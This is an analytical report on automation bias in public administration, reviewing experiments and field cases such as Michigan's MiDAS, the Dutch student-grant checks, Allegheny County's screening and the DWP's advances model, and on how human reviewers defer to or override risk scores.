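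Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the system despite contrary information. For example, a reviewer makes an error of commission by refusing a correct claim because its risk score is 0.9, even though the payslips in the file support it. The claimant is then denied money they are owed.

Errors of omission are harder to see in a benefit office because most of them concern claims that no reviewer opens. Telling reviewers why a claim was flagged can also lead to omissions in the files they do open. A reviewer who knows that an unusual distance to the childcare raised the score may resolve that point and overlook that the parent reported the wrong number of hours.

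### How a number changes a judgement

One route to deference is anchoring, which means that people start from a number and adjust it too little. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how far a risk score pulls people's estimates. They recruited 554 people online and asked each to predict, for 25 real American defendants, the chance that the person would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. One group saw only a short profile. The other also saw the prediction of a statistical model. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated

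influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the model's score, c the average estimate of people who had not seen it, and t the average estimate of people who had. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 that they copied it. If people without the score say 30%, the score is 50%, and people with the score say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. Of the 156 who described their method, 79 said they had used the score as a baseline, and 58 had formed their own view first.

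Moving towards a score is not necessarily a mistake. Green and Chen graded each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, so a perfect prediction received a 1.

| | Average mark | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, and copying it would have made them more accurate still. But Green and Chen knew what every defendant later did, and their model had learned from outcomes of that kind. A benefit model often learns from reviewers' decisions instead, so nobody can be as sure that reviewers should give its score a weight of 0.61.

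A score can also lead reviewers to search less thoroughly for contrary evidence. A reviewer who expects an error can stop looking once one seems to appear, and may read a missing document as confirmation. Psychologists have explained this partly by people's belief that the machine has superior authority and partly by their reluctance to do demanding mental work. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, adds the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. That motive seems plausible in an office where an official may later have to explain why a fraudulent claim was approved.

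People also come to trust a system that has been right before. That is reasonable if they find out when it was wrong, but reviewers often do not. A reviewer who follows the model and refuses a correct claim will usually hear nothing more unless the claimant appeals, so the model seems to have been right. In Green and Chen's laboratory experiment, participants' ratings of the model's accuracy bore no relation to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they assessed. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions also tended to make worse ones.

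The remaining route is poor vigilance, because people find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. If a model's flags were right 98% of the time, a reviewer with 20 flagged files a day would meet a wrong flag about every two and a half days. At the 30% precision of the earlier worked example, 14 of the 20 flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who examined them properly would almost certainly notice. Lapses of vigilance over flagged claims should therefore become more likely as a model gets better. Fewer than 5% of the claims left unflagged by the model in the worked example are wrong, so an official who spot-checks those claims faces the vigilance problem even though the model is mediocre.

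### The Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, tested whether people defer to algorithms in a public-sector decision. Participants read a short description of a hypothetical case about the employment of school teachers in the Netherlands. It included a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. If people defer to a prediction because a machine made it, the first group should have followed it more often than the second.

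The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, found no significant difference in how participants treated the two sources. A later version of the paper added a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, who also treated them alike.

These samples are large enough to rule out a big difference but not a small one. If the 605 people were split evenly between the two kinds of advice and about half of each group followed it, the margin of error on the difference would be around eight percentage points. For the civil servants it would be around five points. A shift of five points would matter to an office that handles tens of thousands of flags a year.

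The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or from experts made no significant difference, so an office could not remove this problem by replacing its model with a panel of specialists.

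Selective adherence is hard to distinguish from ordinary discrimination. Someone who already prefers to dismiss the minority teacher will appear to follow the advice whenever it favours that choice. To separate the two, an experiment has to measure how strongly people's preferences affect their choices when they receive no advice.

The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because they ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials were unusually aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, but at least two other explanations fit the result. Civil servants may differ from the general public regardless of the scandal, because of their training or because they are used to justifying decisions. Or they may have recognised what an experiment about an algorithm and a minority teacher was testing,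 and answered as they thought an official should. No comparable group of civil servants took part before the scandal, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. If awareness is the cause, selective adherence should reappear among officials as memory of the scandal fades, and repeating the experiment now could show whether it has.

Vignettes also leave out much of what could produce deference at work. Participants saw the contradictory evidence on the same page as the prediction, so they did not have to search for it. Their decision was hypothetical, and they had no other files waiting. They also had not used the algorithm for months and seen it apparently succeed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for testing whether the effect of advice changes as people keep using it.

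Vignettes may also overstate deference. A participant with nothing at stake may accept a prediction out of indifference, whereas an official deciding about a real teacher's job would keep reading.

### Scores that widened disparities

Other experiments found that scores did harm when people used them. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the model did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race, as a judge would. When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the model in 30% of their judgements about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

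These differences look larger as percentages than as changes in estimated risk. When the score raised people's predictions, it raised them by an average of 7.7 points for Black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants.

Race did not explain why participants departed from the score once Green and Chen had accounted for other characteristics. Participants estimated a higher risk than the score for people with more prior arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of these on average. The model had already used the criminal record, so participants were counting it twice. A benefit reviewer could easily do the same by treating a low income as a further ground for suspicion when it has already raised the score.

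A score can also change how people act on a risk, even if it doesn't change how large they think the risk is. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online participants, using decisions about pretrial detention and government home improvement loans. Some participants predicted risks and others made decisions, with or without a score. Green and Chen separated the tasks because asking decision-makers about risk would have made them think about it. They used the average prediction for each defendant or loan applicant to estimate the risk that decision-makers perceived.

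The loans experiment is closer to benefits because the loans were meant to help people. The score lowered participants' estimates of the average applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which was more accurate. This should have led to more approvals, but the rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants rejected 8.7% of applicants without a score and 18.8% with one. Green and Chen calculated from simulations that this extra caution cut government aid by 8.3%, compared with a score that only improved predictions.

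In the pretrial experiment, the score reduced the overall detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the rate fell more for white defendants, so the gap between the two groups grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

The inference about caution has a weakness. The participants who predicted risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score, while those who made decisions had no such bonus. If the decision-makers studied the score less closely, they may have gone on thinking that applicants were riskier than the other group predicted, and part of their apparent caution would come from the study's method. The hypothesis is still worth taking seriously for fraud models, because a fraud score draws the reviewer's attention to the risk of paying a claim that should have been refused and contains no information about how a refusal affects someone entitled to the money.

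The participants in both experiments were laypeople, and officials may well behave differently. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment with professionals, in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in hypothetical cases. Showing the judges a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

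For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions. Each made twelve choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, so a good choice earned the professional more.

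One third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

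The professionals who took part followed the two models equally often. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Participants mostly disregarded both models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout.

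The models' advice shifted the professionals' choices even though they followed it only weakly. Without a model, they favoured women somewhat. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians. So a reviewer can reject most of a biased model's advice, and look independent if judged by override rate alone, but still pass on some of the model's bias when its advice always leans the same way.

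Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. Their regressions support this less strongly than the wording suggests. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more strongly with a model than without one. Unlike the Dutch vignettes, this experiment included a group that received no advice. Comparison with that group suggests that ordinary discrimination continued alongside the advice, with little sign that the advice caused or increased it.

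In an experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased recommendations much more readily than the Italian and German professionals did. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five job candidates for interview, first alone and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the recommendation without going against anything in the file. The Italian and German professionals were assessing applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had their own views about which of these mattered.

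### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion is as well documented as automation bias. People forgive an algorithm's mistakes less easily than another person's, so a few visible failures can lead them to stop relying on a useful model. In a benefit office, a reviewer could clear incorrect claims because the last several flags were false alarms. If the office finds the error later, the claimant will owe the overpayment.

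Some people also avoid advice because they worry about how using it will look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers classifying images accepted fewer AI recommendations when others could see how much they relied on them. The difference was equivalent to rejecting 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance was not visible. For the same reason, recording every override might push officials towards the model if their managers regard overrides as errors, or away from it if their managers value independent judgement.

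Expertise reduces over-reliance but can make people more likely to reject correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with laypeople on tutoring decisions assisted by a language model. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 75.5% of the time. The 66% includes tutors who would have made the mistake unaided, but participants who received no suggestions were wrong on these questions significantly less often, so the wrong advice did mislead people. The tutors also often overrode correct suggestions, which lost them some of the benefit of a model that was usually right.

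A separate problem is that people and models often fail on the same cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. On the 76 that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right only 19.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

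The paper interprets this asymmetry as over-reliance, but people did no worse with the AI's help on the questions it got wrong. They probably would have done worse if it had led them astray. They seem mainly to have lacked the knowledge to do better. Reviewers are in a stronger position if they can obtain information the model never had, such as a lease or an explanation from the claimant. If they only reread the data that went into the score, they may repeat its mistakes even without deferring to it.

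### Whether explanations help

Showing reviewers why a claim scored highly may not always help them spot bad reasons. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, review one experiment in which explanations enabled people to detect a model's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

Their own experiment used a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This eases the worry that officers will obey a system blindly, but it also means that even a correct recommendation will have trouble changing an officer's mistaken judgement.

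The form of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. *AI Knows Best?* tested written reasoning and highlighting of the relevant words in the material. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. With written reasoning alone, the tutors lost their advantage over laypeople and were misled about as often. Apparently, a fluent argument can persuade even experienced readers, while highlighting only shows them where to look.

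To use an explanation of a benefit model's score, a reviewer needs to be able to check it against the claim. If the explanation is that the childcare provider is 40 kilometres from the home address, the reviewer can check the distance and may easily find an innocent reason for it. The reviewer can also check that a parent has a low income, but confirming this does not show whether the claim is wrong. Low income accurately explains the score, but it could still mislead a reviewer who takes it for a finding.

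Changing how a score is presented is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a score for pretrial release and lending decisions. Some improved people's predictions, but none led participants to rely on the model more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

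### What the disagreement turns on

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's, while Green and Chen compared a score with no score. People may give considerable weight to any official-looking prediction, whatever its source, which would make both results right. The comparison with no score is the relevant one for an office deciding whether to show reviewers the score, and such comparisons provide strong evidence that seeing a score changes people's judgements.

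The task also matters. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss a court date, so a participant who doubts the score can only replace it with a hunch. Much of a benefit review concerns existing facts, such as last month's earnings or the rent on a lease, so deference should do less damage there. It should do more where the decision depends on an assessment, such as whether two people live as a couple or whether a claimant deliberately concealed something. No experiment described here tests that difference with benefit reviewers.

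Expertise helps people detect wrong advice, as the tutors showed, but it does not reliably help them use good advice. Results for laypeople also do not necessarily apply to officials. The civil servants in the Dutch experiment had a different profession from the earlier participants, and they had also just lived through the scandal at work.

Whether reviewers can see contrary evidence probably explains more of the disagreement between the studies. The Dutch vignettes printed it next to the prediction, and participants showed no special deference to the algorithm. In the Washington experiment, the qualified candidates were equal, so participants had no evidence against the recommendation, and they followed it. Benefit files often lack contrary evidence too, because the claimant has it. The Dutch agency stopped most of the childcare benefits in its sample without ever receiving a complete reply.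 The range of scores reviewers see may also affect whether they defer. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed extreme ones. A reviewer who receives only flagged claims would see only high scores.

The biggest difference between the laboratory and the office is the stakes. A participant who makes a mistake loses at most a small bonus. For officials, mistakes come to light only after a lenient decision, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* points out about bail and lending. A judge learns that a released defendant did not appear, but never whether a detained one would have. Likewise, a reviewer who approves a claim with a risk score of 0.95 may have to explain that decision if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, while a wrongful refusal stays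 hidden unless the claimant contests it. Officials therefore have a reason to follow a high score even when they doubt it. Employers can increase or relieve this pressure. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said that when their own sense of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

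## What caseworkers do with scores in welfare and employment offices

An office can usually count how often its staff override a computer's output, because the case system logs each override, but it can seldom tell whether the staff were right. As the agreement-rate formula shows, a low override rate may mean that the output is good or that nobody examines it. The most useful field evidence comes from places where somebody later reviewed the same cases, usually because something had gone wrong.

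Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials in depth about the algorithmic tools they used. Officials most often said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deference was rare. Interviews probably understate deference, since few people would tell a researcher that they follow the tool every time. Records from some offices differ greatly from these self-reports.

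### Poland's profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish labour offices had to sort registered unemployed people into three profiles. Software scored each person's distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, using 24 items of information from their registration and an interview with a counsellor. The two scores together determined the profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get little of the usual help with jobs and training.

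In this rule-based system, people set the points for each answer, and the software neither re-estimated them from later cases nor looked for fraud. Still, the counsellor was in much the same position as a benefit reviewer, with a computed result on the screen and the power to change it.

In Poland, counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred of the computer-generated profiles of unemployed people. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), written for the Panoptykon Foundation, Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz linked this to lack of time, fear of how superiors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. Counsellors had to justify their decision only if they changed a profile.

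Nobody reassessed the profiles independently, so the share of wrong ones is unknown. But the 24 items probably did not sort more than 99% of people correctly, because two people with identical answers can differ in ways that greatly affect their chances of finding work, such as having a sick parent at home or a former employer who would take them back.

The override rate misses one kind of disagreement. The profile depended on answers that the counsellor typed in, so a counsellor who expected a bad result could rephrase a question or record a more helpful answer. Researchers who interviewed counsellors found that some did this. These workarounds were not recorded as overrides, so the official rate is a minimum for how often counsellors departed from the system. They also gave the ministry no information about which scoring rules were failing, and they helped only people whose counsellor was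 willing to use them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was also rule-based. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, which could make wages and benefits appear to overlap. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer opened. If the claimant did not reply in time, or the answers fitted a preset pattern, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an official's involvement. The penalty was up to four times the overpaid amount, on top of repayment.

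After lawsuits and pressure from politicians, the agency reviewed the findings from the period up to August 2015. The results separate cases the system decided alone from those in which an official had some part.

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | about 40,200 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% |

An earlier batch of some 22,400 fully automated findings had produced an even higher error rate, 93%.

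The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases to officials at random, and the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, for instance because the claimant had replied. "Some human involvement" could also mean very little. Officials took part in roughly 9,900 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew (second row). Some of the claimants in these cases may still have been overpaid, because the review assessed only whether the finding of fraud was correct, and fraud requires intent. A mismatch between two databases is not evidence of intent. An official has to find that evidence by talking to the claimant and the employer, and the agency had cut around a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS.

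Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American systems and highlights who pays for a false positive. Under Michigan's MiDAS system, the claimant paid. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, while a wrong finding had no consequences for the official. Dedyaev contrasts this with a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County, where the county bears the cost if the model picks somebody who did not need help. MiDAS was switched on by one administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

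Dedyaev's measure concerns institutions, not individual reviewers, so it cannot show that staff in Los Angeles examine outputs more carefully. But it helps explain why an office might tolerate staff not examining them carefully. The 44% figure became known only because outsiders forced a review.

### Finding the step that caused the disparity

Human involvement can also add errors of its own. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for students who claimed the higher grant while living at home, in a process with three main steps:

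- A risk profile gave each student a score. Students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. Officials had written these criteria themselves, and the profile did not learn from results.
- Staff went through the high-scoring students and chose by hand which ones to investigate.
- Inspectors visited the address, looked for signs that the student lived there, and sometimes questioned neighbours. DUO then decided on the basis of their report.

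In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about several hundred students whom DUO had accused. Almost all of the students had a migration background. An official inquiry found indirect discrimination the following year. The minister apologised, and the government later set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people.

The lawyers' cases show the combined result of every step, including the decision to hire a lawyer. They cannot show where the disparity arose. If two groups differ in how often they pass each step, the ratios multiply:

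overall disparity = disparity in scores × disparity in staff selection × disparity in findings after a visit

In an invented example, students with a migration background are 1.6 times as likely as other students to get a high score, 1.25 times as likely to be picked by staff once they have one, and 1.5 times as likely to be judged fraudulent after a visit. Together, these three moderate disparities make them three times as likely to lose the grant. If the disparity in scores were removed, they would still be almost 1.9 times as likely to lose it.

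Each step may have contributed. The profile did not use origin, but it did use type of education and distance from the parental home, which are both related to origin. Staff who chose from the list could see names and addresses. An inspector who finds few belongings in a room has to decide whether the student lives elsewhere or owns little. The profile may flag a student who moved in with an aunt near the parental home, and the inspector may also find that student suspicious. To measure the inspectors' contribution, DUO would have needed to send them to students chosen at random, without telling them which visits were random.

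In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) tried to separate the steps a public employment service takes to find candidates for vacancies. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, uses a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. An analyst turns a vacancy into filters and keywords, searches the platform and picks a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

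Overall, men and women did about equally well, but in mid-salary vacancies women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men. The gap in shortlisting across all vacancies narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Candidates aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data, and analysts cannot consider candidates the search does not return.

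No override rate exists for this service. The analyst's own search terms shape the list, the agency keeps no record of the profiles the search left out, and analysts do not write down why they drop someone. The vendor also keeps its ranking method secret, so it is unclear whether the platform learns from past choices. The audit can therefore identify disparities at the shortlisting stage, but it cannot separate the effect of the analyst's judgement from the effect of which candidates the platform offered.

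### Allegheny County's call screeners

The best evidence that officials can catch a model's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 for each referral. A model trained on the county's records produces the score by predicting whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The call screener and a supervisor consider the score and the allegation when deciding whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, the system recommends an investigation by default, and only a supervisor can override it.

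For part of the early period, the system calculated some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners saw miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later reconstructed the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). This gave them a set of real cases in which the displayed score was known to be wrong and staff had received no warning, which an office almost never has.

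They found that the tool moved screeners' decisions closer to the scores. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it needed a supervisor's approval.

Screeners could notice the problem independently because they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, including some of the facts that the faulty inputs had misrepresented. If a family with years of serious referrals received a low score, an experienced screener could find that odd without knowing anything about the model. A benefit reviewer can check a score in the same way when the file contains payslips or a lease, but Michigan's officials often had only a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire.

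The finding is limited because the fault was an accident, so the wrong scores were not randomly assigned to families. De-Arteaga and colleagues also identified wrong scores by comparing them with corrected ones, which can themselves misstate the danger to a child. The study shows that staff noticed corrupted inputs, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a model that had learned something false from accurate inputs.

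*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of the screeners' decisions. If the county had acted on the scores alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners departed from the score in about a third of cases, far more often than staff in the Polish labour offices did.

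A smaller gap does not prove that the departures were correct. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were mixed and depend on the outcome chosen. A model trained to predict removals from home has an advantage when it is tested on removals, while a screener may be trying to judge whether the child is safe tonight. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the same workforce and found that workers knew of this mismatch. The workers relied on details of the call that the model lacked. They also said the organisation pressured them over how often they disagreed with the tool, and they had received little information about how it worked.

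Child protection screeners often did not investigate when the score was high, even though investigating would have protected them from the heavy blame that falls on anyone who leaves a child in danger. Workers in the later randomised trial by Grimon and Mills did not follow the scores mechanically either. Fear of blame evidently has less effect on people who have relevant information of their own and a supervisor to share the decision with.

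### What DWP's figures reveal about its reviewers

DWP's advances model learns from past outcomes. Its referrals are blind, so reviewers cannot knowingly override a score, but their decisions show how often a flag leads to a refusal.

DWP's fairness assessment for 2024-25 also covered groups other than the older claimants described earlier. The last column here shows each group's relative likelihood of being both flagged and refused, which is its relative likelihood of being flagged multiplied by its relative likelihood of refusal once flagged.

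| Group, and comparison group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24, against 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 55 to 65, against 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness, against none reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

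The reviewers reduced the disparity for people aged 55 to 65 from 2.8 to 1.6 by clearing more of that age group's requests, but left the disparity for non-UK nationals almost unchanged. Staff refused flagged requests from non-UK nationals no more often than those from UK nationals, so non-UK nationals were at least about 2.3 times as likely to be checked and then approved.

DWP regards it as a good sign if a group's two ratios point in the same direction. Couples pass this test because the model flags them less often and staff also refuse them less often. But a flag on a couple is only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal as a flag on a single claimant. If staff refused, say, 40% of flagged single claimants, they would refuse about 10% of flagged couples. That suggests the model flags couples too readily, even though it flags them less often than single people. The same applies, less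 strongly, to people who report an illness. Nationality fails DWP's test, yet staff confirm flags on the two nationality groups at nearly the same rate, which many statisticians would count in the model's favour.

Both readings assume that the reviewers are right. If they were slightly too suspicious of foreign claimants, the true figure would be below 0.97, and the model would look worse. Withholding the score from reviewers does not prevent this error, because they still see the claimant's details.

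An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 had already found significant disparities in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The published analysis for 2024-25 tests only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's voluntary equality questions to test the others. According to the analysis, reported illness cannot be used as a proxy for disability, or a couple's claim as a proxy for marriage. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, in evidence quoted in Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). DWP could reduce the problem by putting the equality questions to a sample of flagged claimants afterwards, although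 people who have just been refused money may not want to answer.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns about nationality and the advances model. It sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). As with the Dutch benefits model, leaving nationality out would not by itself remove the disparity.

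The main public count of staff decisions is still the figure of about 7,000 refusals that Schofield reported to the Public Accounts Committee. The committee also received an assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July, with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), and published the assessment in September.

### The October answer and the November test

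*Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026) is a written parliamentary question and answer. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood replied for the government on 22 October that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures.

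The answer is consistent with everything DWP has published only if it is read narrowly. The advances model refers requests for an advance, not claims, and sends them to an employee for review, not to a fraud investigator. A reader who did not know about the model would probably conclude that DWP has no machine-learning model that sends people for checks. DWP had already published relative referral and refusal rates by age, so it could have supplied part of what Spencer wanted by describing the advances model.

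Less than a month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, the programme that checks claims already in payment. DWP says the model will only help select cases and staff will make every decision. Researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The test does not contradict the October answer either, since DWP distinguishes a review from a fraud investigation. For claimants, the difference may be small at first. In a review, DWP asks for documents such as bank statements, and claimants who do not respond can lose the benefit.

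The programme provides a baseline for judging the new model. According to the spending watchdog's report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25 to be incorrect, against an expected 24%. If the model raised the share to 40%, each reviewer would find twice as many incorrect claims in the same time. The share could also rise because reviewers look harder for errors once they learn that a computer picks the cases. DWP can distinguish the two effects if it keeps the source of each case hidden from reviewers and mixes in claims chosen at random, as it does for advances.

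"Incorrect" covers more than fraud. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a guide for advisers and claimants, explains that a review may find that somebody receives too much or too little. A model trained mainly on overpayments would direct staff away from people who are paid too little. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), people missed out on £3.7 billion of benefit in 2025-26 because of their own mistakes, and official underpayments came to another £1.2 billion.

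Millions of claimants will go through these reviews in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme. The study draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been reviewed. Such interviews can show how a review feels and where communication fails, but 22 interviews cannot show how often staff reach the wrong result.

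### The conditions that produce rubber-stamping

Time may matter more than attitude. Suppose a reviewer needs a minutes to confirm a flag and o minutes to clear it, because clearing means calling the claimant, waiting for documents and writing up reasons. If the office allows T minutes per file on average, the largest share of flags the reviewer can clear is

(T − a) / (o − a)

If confirming a flag takes 10 minutes, clearing one takes 40, and a reviewer has an average of 22 minutes per file, about what a day of 20 files allows, the reviewer can clear at most 12/30, or 40%, of files. In the earlier worked example, 70% of flagged claims were correct. Even a reviewer who recognised every correct claim at a glance would have time to clear only 40 of the 70 in each hundred files and would have to penalise the other 30. That is a false confirmation rate of 43%, which training in automation bias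 would not lower. Clearing all 70 would require an average of 31 minutes per file. These times are illustrative, and in offices where approving a claim is quicker, time pressure favours approval instead. An office can find out which applies by timing both.

Requirements to give reasons have a similar effect. Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile, and Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the highest scores. Managers have good reason for such rules, since an unexplained override may reflect favouritism or prejudice. But if agreeing with the score needs no explanation, it becomes the easier choice in every doubtful case. Allegheny's experience suggests that staff can manage the requirement when they have strong information, because screeners there used the procedure anyway, but a counsellor who only vaguely senses that a profile is unfair has much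 less to offer as a written reason.

The government and DWP set the targets for reducing fraud and error. Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that Targeted Case Review had initially returned seven pounds for every pound spent, then corrected this to say that DWP had initially expected such a return. The government has promised £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030-31. DWP also aims to cut overpayments to 2.8% of welfare spending by 2028-29, while the rate for Universal Credit alone was 8.5% in 2025-26. None of these figures is a quota for individual reviewers, but they mean that the department gets credit for finding errors and none for clearing correct claims quickly.

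The figures so far do not show reviewers inventing errors to meet expectations. The 20% finding rate is mild evidence against it, because it was four percentage points below what DWP had planned for. The programme still saved £581 million over the three years to 2024-25, 11% more than expected, so the department can tolerate reviews that find no errors. The temptation to invent errors would be greater if savings also fell short.

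Blame affects how offices classify mistakes as well as how individuals make decisions. When a claimant misstates income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though it holds that information in its own records. The National Audit Office has objected to this practice since 2018-19 and regards such cases as official errors. The resulting overpayments came to £62 million in the benefits measured in 2025-26. A reviewer who follows DWP's classification will record the claimant's mistake but not the department's failure to check its own data.

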